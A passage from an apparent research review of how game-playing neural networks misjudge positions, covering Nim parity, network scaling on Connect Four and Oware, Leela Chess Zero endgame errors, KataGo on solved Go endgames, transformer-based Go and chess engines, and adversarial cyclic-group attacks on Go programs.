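
Lan and colleagues used a strong version of KataGo to decide which positions other networks had misjudged, so they couldn't count any error that KataGo shared. Games that a computer can solve exactly don't have this problem. When Romein and Bal solved Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, they found that the two top programs played a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases (Husna and Müller, 2025, *Analysing KataGo*). People had assumed that both programs were almost perfect.

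### Nim and parity

Nim is one of the simplest games with a complete solution. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The nim-sum shows who is winning. It is the sum of the heap sizes in binary, added without carrying, so a column with an odd number of ones gives 1 and a column with an even number gives 0. Here is the nim-sum for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

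```
1         0 0 0 1
3         0 0 1 1
5         0 1 0 1
7         0 1 1 1
9         1 0 0 1
          -------
nim-sum   1 0 0 1
```

The player to move can win whenever the nim-sum isn't zero, by making it zero. In this position, taking the whole heap of nine leaves an even number of ones in every column. Any reply changes one heap, so at least one column becomes odd again. The first player can then make the nim-sum zero again by shrinking a heap that has a one in the leftmost odd column. This continues until the first player takes the last counter.

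The rule therefore depends on parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Changing any one digit in a column flips the column's parity, so if one digit is hidden, the others give no clue to that parity. In Go or chess, seeing most of the board is usually enough for a decent guess.

A network can easily represent parity. For 20 digits, one layer of 20 units is enough. The first unit switches on when there is at least one 1, the second when there are at least two, and so on. The output alternately adds and subtracts these units, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. But training has to find these weights, and it gets little feedback on partial progress because a network that uses only 19 of the 20 digits does no better than chance.

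### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim and compared their moves with the correct ones. The programs used an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over long inputs, with a hidden state of 128 numbers. Its input had one digit for each counter, showing whether that counter was still on the board. The starting heaps had 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13.

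| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Accuracy in predicting the winner | Accuracy of always predicting a win for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The last column follows from the rule. With five heaps, each arrangement of the first four is balanced by exactly one size of the fifth, so only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing for the player to move. A network that called every position winning would be right 90% of the time, so the 90% accuracy on five heaps is weak evidence that the network learned anything about parity.

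The network's choice of moves is better evidence. Its policy was much more accurate than random play on five heaps but hardly any better on seven. It gave almost every move from the seven-heap starting position the same probability and rated the outcome as about even. No winning move stood out even after more than four million simulations.

Even on five heaps, the program favored the right move in some positions and the wrong one in others. It gave 97.9% probability to the winning first move, which is to take the whole heap of nine. With the heap of seven reduced to five, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, although the only winning move was to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The search tried that winning move about once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million. The network must also have given the resulting position a poor evaluation, since a good one on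 the first try would have led the search to try the move more often.

Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it can win from the starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly from every position. A champion can avoid positions it would misplay, but an adversary can try to force it into them. A program's record against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist attack.

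They attribute the breakdown to networks' trouble learning parity, which self-play makes worse. Early games between weak players often end with the wrong winner, so the network trains on wrong labels. Even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce parity learning to guesswork. Without guidance from the network, the search can't produce better games for it to learn from.

The 2026 version of their paper includes two controlled experiments on five heaps. In one, they replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The table reached about 80% accuracy, and it chose moves about twice as accurately as the network. Self-play could therefore provide much of the right information on a board this small, but the network failed to learn it.

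In the other, each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis take this as further evidence that parity is the problem. But their altered game is easier in almost every way, so it doesn't isolate parity very well.

### Different inputs and step-by-step networks

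In *AI Challenge*, Friedman (2017) asked whether a computer could work out perfect Nim without being told the strategy. In *NIM/Deep Learning*, Shipman (2017) quotes a reply from the deep learning specialist John Schulman, who gave a recurrent network the heaps in binary, one at a time. Trained on correct answers, the network learned to compute the nim-sum of up to ten heaps, each with at most 31 counters. Schulman expected self-play to need far more games but saw no fundamental obstacle. Shipman objected that giving the network binary digits was cheating, since converting the heaps to binary is part of the solution.

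Writing the heap sizes in binary doesn't solve the problem by itself, however. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, trained an ordinary feed-forward network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on a million Nim positions with every winning move labelled. Each position had 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, written in binary. Given only the current board, the network chose a winning move in about 8% of new positions. When the input also included the previous board, a network of the same design chose one in 99.998%.

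The previous board helps because it always had a nim-sum of zero in this experiment. The new nim-sum then depends only on the heap that changed, so the network doesn't have to combine all 20 heaps. If the heaps were 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduced the 5 to 4, only the last binary digit of that heap would change. The player would then need a move that changes only the last digit of another heap, such as reducing the 3 to 2.

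The network still learned this slowly. After 23 passes through the training data, it was right only 54% of the time, and in almost all its mistakes only the lowest digit of the required change was wrong. These results come from a single training run, and the method works only if the previous board was balanced.

Riis also tried computing the nim-sum by playing games to the end. If both players always take one counter, who wins shows whether the total number of counters is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Games in which players take two, four or eight counters where possible give the other digits. Networks trained to imitate these four ways of playing correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost. With only the first way, they detected 54% of the won positions.

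Riis proves that shallow networks can't compute parity if they have a fixed number of layers and their weights and thresholds can't grow with the input. The theorem doesn't rule out the 20-unit solution above, because its thresholds rise to 20. The networks in the experiments don't have these restrictions either, so the theorem doesn't explain why the one-board network failed. A learning bias is a better explanation, and giving the network different information or more steps can help overcome it.

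### Larger networks and rare positions

Nim is an extreme case, and in many games larger networks do play better. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware (a version of Awari) and checkers. The programs used plain feed-forward networks with three hidden layers and 300 search steps per move.

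In Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength γ follows a power law in the number of weights N:

γ ∝ N^a

Here a is a constant for each game. A player's chance of beating another is its γ divided by the sum of both players' γ, and Elo ratings rise with the logarithm of γ. Each tenfold increase in the network's size therefore adds the same number of Elo points, until the program approaches perfect play.

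Position frequencies in the training games also follow a power law. The nth most common position appears about 1/n^α times as often as the most common one, with α usually between 0.8 and 1. This happens mostly because the game branches. If every turn offers ten moves, the number of possible positions grows tenfold each turn, and each one appears a tenth as often as those a turn earlier.

Neumann and Gros compared Connect Four networks with an exact solver and found that larger networks were closer to the true results, but errors generally increased as positions became rarer. This is surprising because the rarer positions tend to occur later in the game and are much easier to solve by search. How often a position appeared in training mattered more than how hard it was to solve.

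They compare this with a theory of language models in which a network learns separate skills, the most frequent first, and each skill takes up a fixed amount of its capacity. If α is 1, learning a skill that is 100 times rarer requires a network about 100 times larger. Making the skill 100 times more common in the training data would have a similar effect and take far fewer resources. The comparison is only a rough guide, because board positions aren't separate skills and the measured errors rose smoothly with rarity. But it suggests why a larger network may do little for a very rare class of positions, such as looping groups.

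Neumann and Gros also cite Ruoss and colleagues, who varied how often each position appeared when they trained transformers on chess. The transformers did better on chess puzzles when every position appeared equally often than when positions appeared as often as they do in human games. Developers can therefore change how often rare positions appear in training.

In Oware and checkers, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. These games usually end with few pieces on the board, so the same simple endings appear again and again. Checkers, for example, has only 992 positions with just two kings. In Oware, larger networks were better than smaller ones at predicting results from late positions, but worse at predicting them from early positions.

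The largest Oware network first improved on early positions and then got worse at them. Neumann and Gros suggest that the correct evaluation of an opening changes as both players improve, while the result of a nearly finished game stays the same. A large network may therefore keep what it learned about endings but lose some of what it learned about openings. However, removing all late positions from training didn't fix the problem, and different training settings produced stronger Oware programs, so size alone wasn't the cause. Go and chess games don't usually end in such a small set of positions, so there is no particular reason to expect the same decline in those games.

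### Leela Chess Zero and perfect endgames

Chess endgame tables give the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test an early and a late network from one generation of Leela Chess Zero. They covered every three- and four-piece endgame in which a player could make a meaningful mistake, and counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

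| Endgame | Positions | Early network | Early network with search | Late network | Late network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
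| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
| **All six** | **20,633,233** | **2,061,880** | **171,936** | **47,581** | **714** |

Without search, the early network made a mistake in 10% of these positions and the late network in 0.23%. A search of 400 simulations reduced the late network's error rate to about 0.003%. With three pieces, the late network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search and none with it.

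Haque and colleagues also found that rarity mattered. When they grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate, the network alone made more mistakes in the groups with fewer positions. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the network made mistakes in about 2% of those, compared with 0.25% of all positions. They measured rarity by counting positions in the tables and did not check how often each kind had appeared in training.

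Search also introduced some mistakes. In one position, the network preferred a winning king move to one that only drew, with probabilities of 7.3% and 7.0%. But it rated the position after the drawing move higher, at 0.283 against 0.271. A short search gave these ratings more weight and switched to the draw. A longer search reached later positions that the network evaluated more accurately, and switched back. In another example, the search still preferred a draw at 1,600 simulations and settled on the win only after about 2,700.

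More search eventually corrected the mistakes that Haque and colleagues examined in detail, but other positions are much harder. According to Husna and Müller, some five-piece endgames were far too hard for even the strongest Leela network with a deep search. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a real game in which Leela searched more than a million positions and still missed a forced checkmate in five moves.

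Success with search can also hide how little the network has learned. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared AlphaZero with the true values of a game and found that it played perfectly with search but much worse without it. Training rewarded a policy that was good enough for search to correct its mistakes.

A network can represent perfect play in at least the simplest endgames. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks, with weights set by hand, that always force checkmate with a king and rook, or a king and queen, against a lone king. These networks store the distance to checkmate for each position. A version that used general rules for the rook endgame forced checkmate against every defence from only 8.7% of positions. Storing the distances was evidently much easier than writing a compact rule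 that always works.

### KataGo and an exact Go solver

Nobody can solve a full game of Go, but some endgames split into small, independent areas surrounded by safe stones. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results, much as the nim-sum combines heaps. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo.

The tests used 22 published problems in which White, moving first, wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used modified versions with clearer boundaries, 126 positions from perfect continuations of some of these problems, and 371 simpler positions derived from one of them. The weak network had 6 blocks and the strong one had 18. The table shows how often each network chose a correct move, averaged over five runs.

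| Positions | Weak network | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 simpler positions | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The strong network did better on every set, but it was both larger and much stronger in ordinary play, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training. The easier sets also have more correct moves to choose from, often four to ten instead of one or two.

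Even a low error rate matters when one mistake loses the game. With the strong network and 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win against the solver in 90.8% of games that started from the 126 positions. A player who chooses correctly 98.3% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting six moves in a row right.

The weak network improved steadily with more search but still solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems at 102,400 visits. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In one modified problem, it started choosing a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search continued. KataGo rated both winning and losing moves as likely to win, so extra visits couldn't reliably distinguish them. In another problem, it never settled on the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits.

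Husna and Müller noticed that KataGo often had trouble with long corridors of similar value and preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. The strong network found the locally most valuable move in 82.4% of the 125 positions from perfect games where the solver could identify a single best local gain, but it found a winning move 92.6% of the time. Such small losses usually don't change who wins, so training does less to remove them.

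### Which errors remain

Larger networks evaluated Connect Four positions more accurately, but they too were generally less accurate on rare positions than on common ones. The balance of the training data can matter more than capacity, as in Oware. When a network can learn a rare class of positions, adding examples of that class should usually be more efficient than enlarging the whole network.

Training sharply reduced Leela's endgame mistakes, and search removed most of the rest. It is harder to tell whether KataGo's mistakes on half-point problems come from its design or its training. A stronger network helped, but deep search sometimes didn't. Husna and Müller did not train KataGo on these problems, so training on more examples might fix many of the mistakes.

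Nim is the strongest example here of a failure that more data alone doesn't fix, since the one-board network was still at 8% after training on a million correctly labelled positions. There is much less evidence on size. Riis tested only one width, and Zhou and Riis report that extra LSTM layers often made training unstable. Changing the input or processing the heaps one at a time did help, so a network's design can matter a great deal even when it can represent the right rule.

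## Hybrid and transformer engines, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have also changed how Go networks judge looping groups by redesigning the networks. In the 2025 paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. It lost to the cyclic adversary about a third as often as a purely convolutional network trained on the same games.

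Ju and colleagues mainly blame convolution for AlphaZero's trouble with patterns that span the board. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project website for the cyclic attack, concludes that the defeat of the team's pure transformer rules out convolution as the root cause. The two results are compatible, because one team compared error rates on a fixed set of positions and the other trained an attacker to find whatever weakness remained.

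### How ResTNet combines convolution and attention

ResTNet's convolutional blocks are the same residual blocks that AlphaZero uses. In its transformer blocks, every point on the board is a separate token, so the network only has to rearrange the grid into a list and back. Tseng and colleagues' earlier transformer merged four points into each token.

Ju and colleagues first compared different orders of blocks on a 9×9 board. They trained each six-block network by self-play on a million games, then tested it in 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move. In this selection of their results, R is a residual block and T is a transformer block.

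| Order of blocks | Weights (millions) | Milliseconds per evaluation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 7.1 | 3.1 | 54.6% |
| RRRRRT | 6.6 | 3.7 | 56.0% |
| RRTRRT | 6.0 | 4.6 | 60.8% |
| RRRTRT | 6.0 | 4.6 | 49.1% |
| TRRRRT | 6.0 | 4.6 | 43.9% |
| TTTTTT | 3.4 | 8.1 | 39.9% |

The pure transformer did worst of these six, but it had less than half as many weights as the pure convolutional network. It was also slow enough that it could evaluate fewer than two-fifths as many positions in two seconds. Its low win rate therefore doesn't show that attention works badly for evaluating Go positions.

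The order of the blocks seems to matter a lot. Moving one transformer block one place later, from RRTRRT to RRRTRT, cut the win rate by almost 12 points without changing the network's size or speed. Some of that gap could be due to chance, since each result appears to come from a single training run.

For the full 19×19 board, Ju and colleagues extended the best pattern to ten blocks, RRRTRRTRRT, and compared it with ten residual blocks. To save computation, they trained both networks on the same million games between strong human players on Tygem, an online Go server, instead of using self-play. Both networks stored 256 numbers per point and trained for the same number of steps.

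The convolutional network had the advantage of more weights than ResTNet. In the 9×9 experiments, replacing one residual block with a transformer block removed more than half a million weights. ResTNet takes longer per evaluation, but at five seconds per move it still won 60.9% of its games against four KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

### Results on loops and ladders

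| Test on the 19×19 board | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on circular patterns | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Successful attacks by the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The first test used late positions from 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo. Ju and colleagues added an output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. The error is the average squared difference from the true owner. Predicting the wrong owner with full confidence at every point gives an error of 4, while predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of 1.

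ResTNet's average error of 1.07 is therefore no better than predicting even chances in every game. But its error varied widely, from below 0.1 in four games to above 2 in four others. The convolutional network's error was above 3 in 12 of the 24 games, so it was confidently wrong in half of them.

In the second test, both networks played on from an earlier point in each game, with a circular pattern already on the board. They played the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 openings. ResTNet lost less often than the convolutional network from every opening, so a few easy positions can't explain its advantage. It still lost half its games from its worst opening.

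A network that can tell late in a game whether a loop will be captured may still fail to prevent the capture. The convolutional network evaluated the late positions of three games almost perfectly, with errors below 0.005, but when it played from the openings of those games, it lost 67%, 80% and 93% of the time. Ju and colleagues don't report how many visits the networks used in these games, which makes the win rates harder to compare with those of earlier attacks.

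To test what the networks had already learned about ladders, Ju and colleagues froze each one and trained only a new output to predict whether a chased group would escape. They trained it on more than 1.6 million ladders from the Tygem games and tested it on another 166,500, with equal numbers of escapes and captures in the dataset. Uncertain predictions counted as wrong, so the convolutional network's 59% can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. ResTNet's advantage fits David Wu's much earlier finding that ladders become easier when a layer can carry information along a whole diagonal.

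Ju and colleagues also examined attention patterns in the transformer blocks. In one position, attention from a single point went only to white stones that would survive to the end of the game, although those stones were spread across the board. This suggests that the network had learned something about life and death beyond local shapes, but a few chosen examples can't show how the network evaluates whether a loop is safe.

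### Depth, training data and self-play

The convolutional network misjudged loops even though it had never trained on self-play games. Self-play therefore isn't necessary for this kind of failure, which weakens the suggestion by Tseng and colleagues that self-play is the likely remaining cause, though it could still make the problem worse. Human games may also contain too few endangered loops for a network to learn to judge them.

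A shortage of loops in the training data doesn't by itself explain the difference between the two networks either, because they trained on the same games. ResTNet seems to have learned a better rule from the same few examples, or to have generalized better from ordinary groups. This is the clearest evidence so far that architecture affects how often a Go network misjudges loops.

It is less clear which part of the architecture helped. Ten residual blocks contain 20 convolutions, and information must travel at least 16 steps along the stones between opposite corners of a square ring with nine stones on a side. This leaves few convolutions for further calculation. A transformer block can connect those corners in one step, so attention may have helped mainly by making up for a lack of depth.

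If so, the benefit could shrink in a much deeper network. Greater depth didn't solve the problem for KataGo, whose 40-block network still lost to the cyclic attack. To separate the effects of depth and attention, researchers could train a 40-block convolutional network on the same Tygem games and repeat the tests.

They would also need to train each design several times, because two networks of the same design can learn different rules. Adding a pure transformer would show whether mixing the two kinds of block matters or attention alone is enough. Ju and colleagues tested the pure transformer's playing strength on 9×9 but didn't test it on loops.

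### Why fixed and adaptive tests disagree

Nobody has reported training an adversary against ResTNet. The adversary used to test it was trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues leave other attacks to future work. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe in this kind of test, losing only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, but fine-tuning the adversary raised that to 78%. The 2.5% isn't directly comparable with ResTNet's 23.91%, because ResTNet's games started with circular patterns already on the board.

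A fixed test estimates how often a network fails on a particular sample. An adaptive attacker looks for any failure that it can reproduce. Suppose a network misjudges a share p of all kinds of loop, and an attacker tries k different kinds chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of loops misjudged | One kind tried | 10 kinds tried | 300 kinds tried |
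|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 24% | 24% | 94% | over 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |

In this simplified example, reducing the error rate from 70% to 24% matters a lot to an attacker who can try only one kind of loop, but hardly at all to one who can try ten. Even a network that is right 99% of the time probably loses to an attacker with enough attempts, and an attacker who finds a loop that works can reuse it in every game.

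A real attacker's training favours moves that have already brought some success, which can make its search much faster than choosing loops at random. But the victim has to build the loop and then leave it undefended. Some errors may be impossible to exploit because the victim's play never leads to the positions where they occur.

For the same reason, fixed tests can make a network look weaker than it is. The 24 openings come from games against KataGo, and a different network might have avoided those loops if it had started from an empty board.

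Fixed positions are still the better way to compare two architectures, because both networks face the same problems. An adaptive attack tests each network differently, and the result depends partly on how well the attacker's training went. To measure robustness, researchers could fine-tune the same adversary separately against ResTNet and the convolutional network, then compare the compute it needs to win half its games against each. ResTNet might be harder to attack, but its current results can't show by how much.

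### Attention in Leela Chess Zero

The developers of Leela Chess Zero had already switched to transformers while Go researchers were testing these designs. Matovic dates this to 2022 in the forum thread *Lc0 Blog Post*. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the BT4 transformer was 270 Elo points stronger than the project's best convolutional network when both played without search, which corresponds to an expected score of about 83%. BT4 also used fewer weights and less computation.

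Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the design in detail. It uses one token for each of the 64 squares and adds a step called Geometric Attention Bias. In ordinary attention, the network scores how relevant square j is to square i by comparing i's query qᵢ with j's key kⱼ. Chessformer adds a number B for each pair of squares:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(i, j)

Here d is the length of the query and key. The network turns these scores into weights using exponentials, so raising one square's score by 3 makes its weight about 20 times larger relative to the others.

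To calculate B, the network first compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers. It uses that list to decide how much of each of several learned templates to include:

B = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + …

Each template T is a table with one number for every pair of squares, and the amounts w depend on the position. Each attention head (one of the sets of comparisons that a layer runs in parallel) has its own mixture of templates. In one example from Monroe and colleagues, the ordinary part of attention highlights important pieces, while the bias highlights squares a rook's move from c1. Together they direct attention from White's rook on c1 to a pinned black knight on c5.

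The design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's playing strength, and versions that used it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The idea predates the 2026 paper. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), BT4 already included the same component, which is named "smolgen" in Leela's code.

Monroe and colleagues argue that an earlier chess transformer represented the locations of squares poorly because it treated the board as one long line. This weakened attention most between opposite corners, even though a bishop or queen can travel between them in one move. Transformers can therefore have very different inductive biases, so one transformer's failure on loops doesn't establish how all of them will behave.

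Geometric Attention Bias would probably help less with Go groups. Chess pieces move in a few patterns, which a network can store as templates. Whether two distant Go stones are connected depends on every stone along the path between them, and the number of possible paths is enormous. Monroe and colleagues also found that the bias responds mainly to broad features, such as the stage of the game, and much less to the locations of individual pieces. A Go network with this component would need another way to follow a loop around the board.

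### KataGo's transformer networks

KataGo adopted transformers much later. The release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, list experimental code for training them, but the playing program couldn't run them yet. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official release to support them. Its announcement described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks but gave no figure for the gain.

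Version 1.18 made transformers run faster and fixed some rules problems in the code that generates training games. On 25 August, the developers uploaded the first transformers to the public training run and prepared to use them for self-play. By 15 September, they reported that training was fast and healthy but that problems with it were probably keeping the networks weaker than they should be.

The strongest network in the run is now a transformer called kata1-tf3-b11c768. If the name follows KataGo's usual pattern, it has 11 blocks and stores 768 numbers per point. A large convolutional network that joined the run in April has 40 blocks of the same width. Block counts aren't a reliable way to compare depth, though, because the two kinds of block may contain different numbers of layers.

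As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of these transformers on cyclic groups. AI Sensei, which uses one of them to analyse its customers' games, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This is encouraging, but AI Sensei gives no error rate and doesn't mention cyclic groups. KataGo's ratings can't show whether the transformers misjudge these groups either, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which may all make the same mistake.

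The switch is a good opportunity to compare architectures. KataGo released its first transformers before using them for self-play, so they presumably learned mostly from games that convolutional networks had played. Those games include the looping positions that Wu and others had been adding since December 2022. Testing the last convolutional networks and the first transformers on the same new loops, without search, would show how much each design had learned from similar data.

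Researchers comparing architectures would have to choose the networks carefully, because KataGo also introduced a new training method, Muon, that lets networks learn much faster than its previous methods did. A change of method can affect which rules a network learns, even if its architecture stays the same. One possible control is a convolutional network that KataGo added in March 2026, which an outside contributor had trained with a new optimizer, mostly on KataGo's public data.

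Fine-tuning on different games could also distort the comparison. The KataGo project warns that a privately trained network called FD3, which may be slightly stronger than the official networks of April 2025, might lack some of their later blind-spot repairs. A network can evidently gain strength in ordinary games without getting better at loops. After comparing the networks on fixed positions, researchers would still need to train an adversary against a transformer to check for weaknesses that the test missed.

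### Two human results from 2026

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* dates the victory to 21 July 2026. That was eight days before KataGo's first official release with transformer support, so the program probably used a convolutional network, though it is unclear which network it was.

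Shin won by playing ordinary Go with a handicap. He started with two extra stones, the Go teacher Nate Morse explains in an interview with Frank Lantz in *go lives* (2026). KataGo received half a point for moving second, compared with the roughly 7.5 points that would make an even game fair. Morse estimates that this gave Shin a lead of about 18.5 points. The organisers had also toned down some of KataGo's settings, including those that make it play more aggressively when it gives a handicap.

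Shin lost the first game after starting a fight in the centre. In the second, Shin played a long corner sequence that human players had memorised with the help of AI analysis, then survived a later fight. Shin won the third by 11.5 points, so KataGo had recovered only about seven points of the initial lead. The cyclic attack usually produces much larger margins, and nothing in Morse's account suggests that Shin used it.

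The result is still impressive. According to Morse, FineArt wins about 90% of its games against professionals with the same handicap, although most of those games are casual and fast. But PC Gamer's headline is accurate only for ordinary play, because Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, had already beaten KataGo repeatedly with the cyclic attack.

Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, described something much closer to that attack in August 2026. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Ke as saying on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to play very badly. He said the human makes confusing moves, and the program follows along until its position collapses. According to Ke, this works even after giving the program nine extra stones, and it is a bug unrelated to real playing strength.

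Ke also said that researchers had first used a very weak program to beat strong ones, and that people then learned to copy it. This matches the history of the cyclic adversary, and Pelrine had won a game after giving the same nine-stone handicap, so Ke was probably talking about looping groups. Ke was describing today's best programs, but the report names only AlphaGo and doesn't include the network, the amount of search or any game records. Ke's remarks are weak evidence that the newest engines remain vulnerable, and they don't show whether anyone has beaten a KataGo transformer this way.
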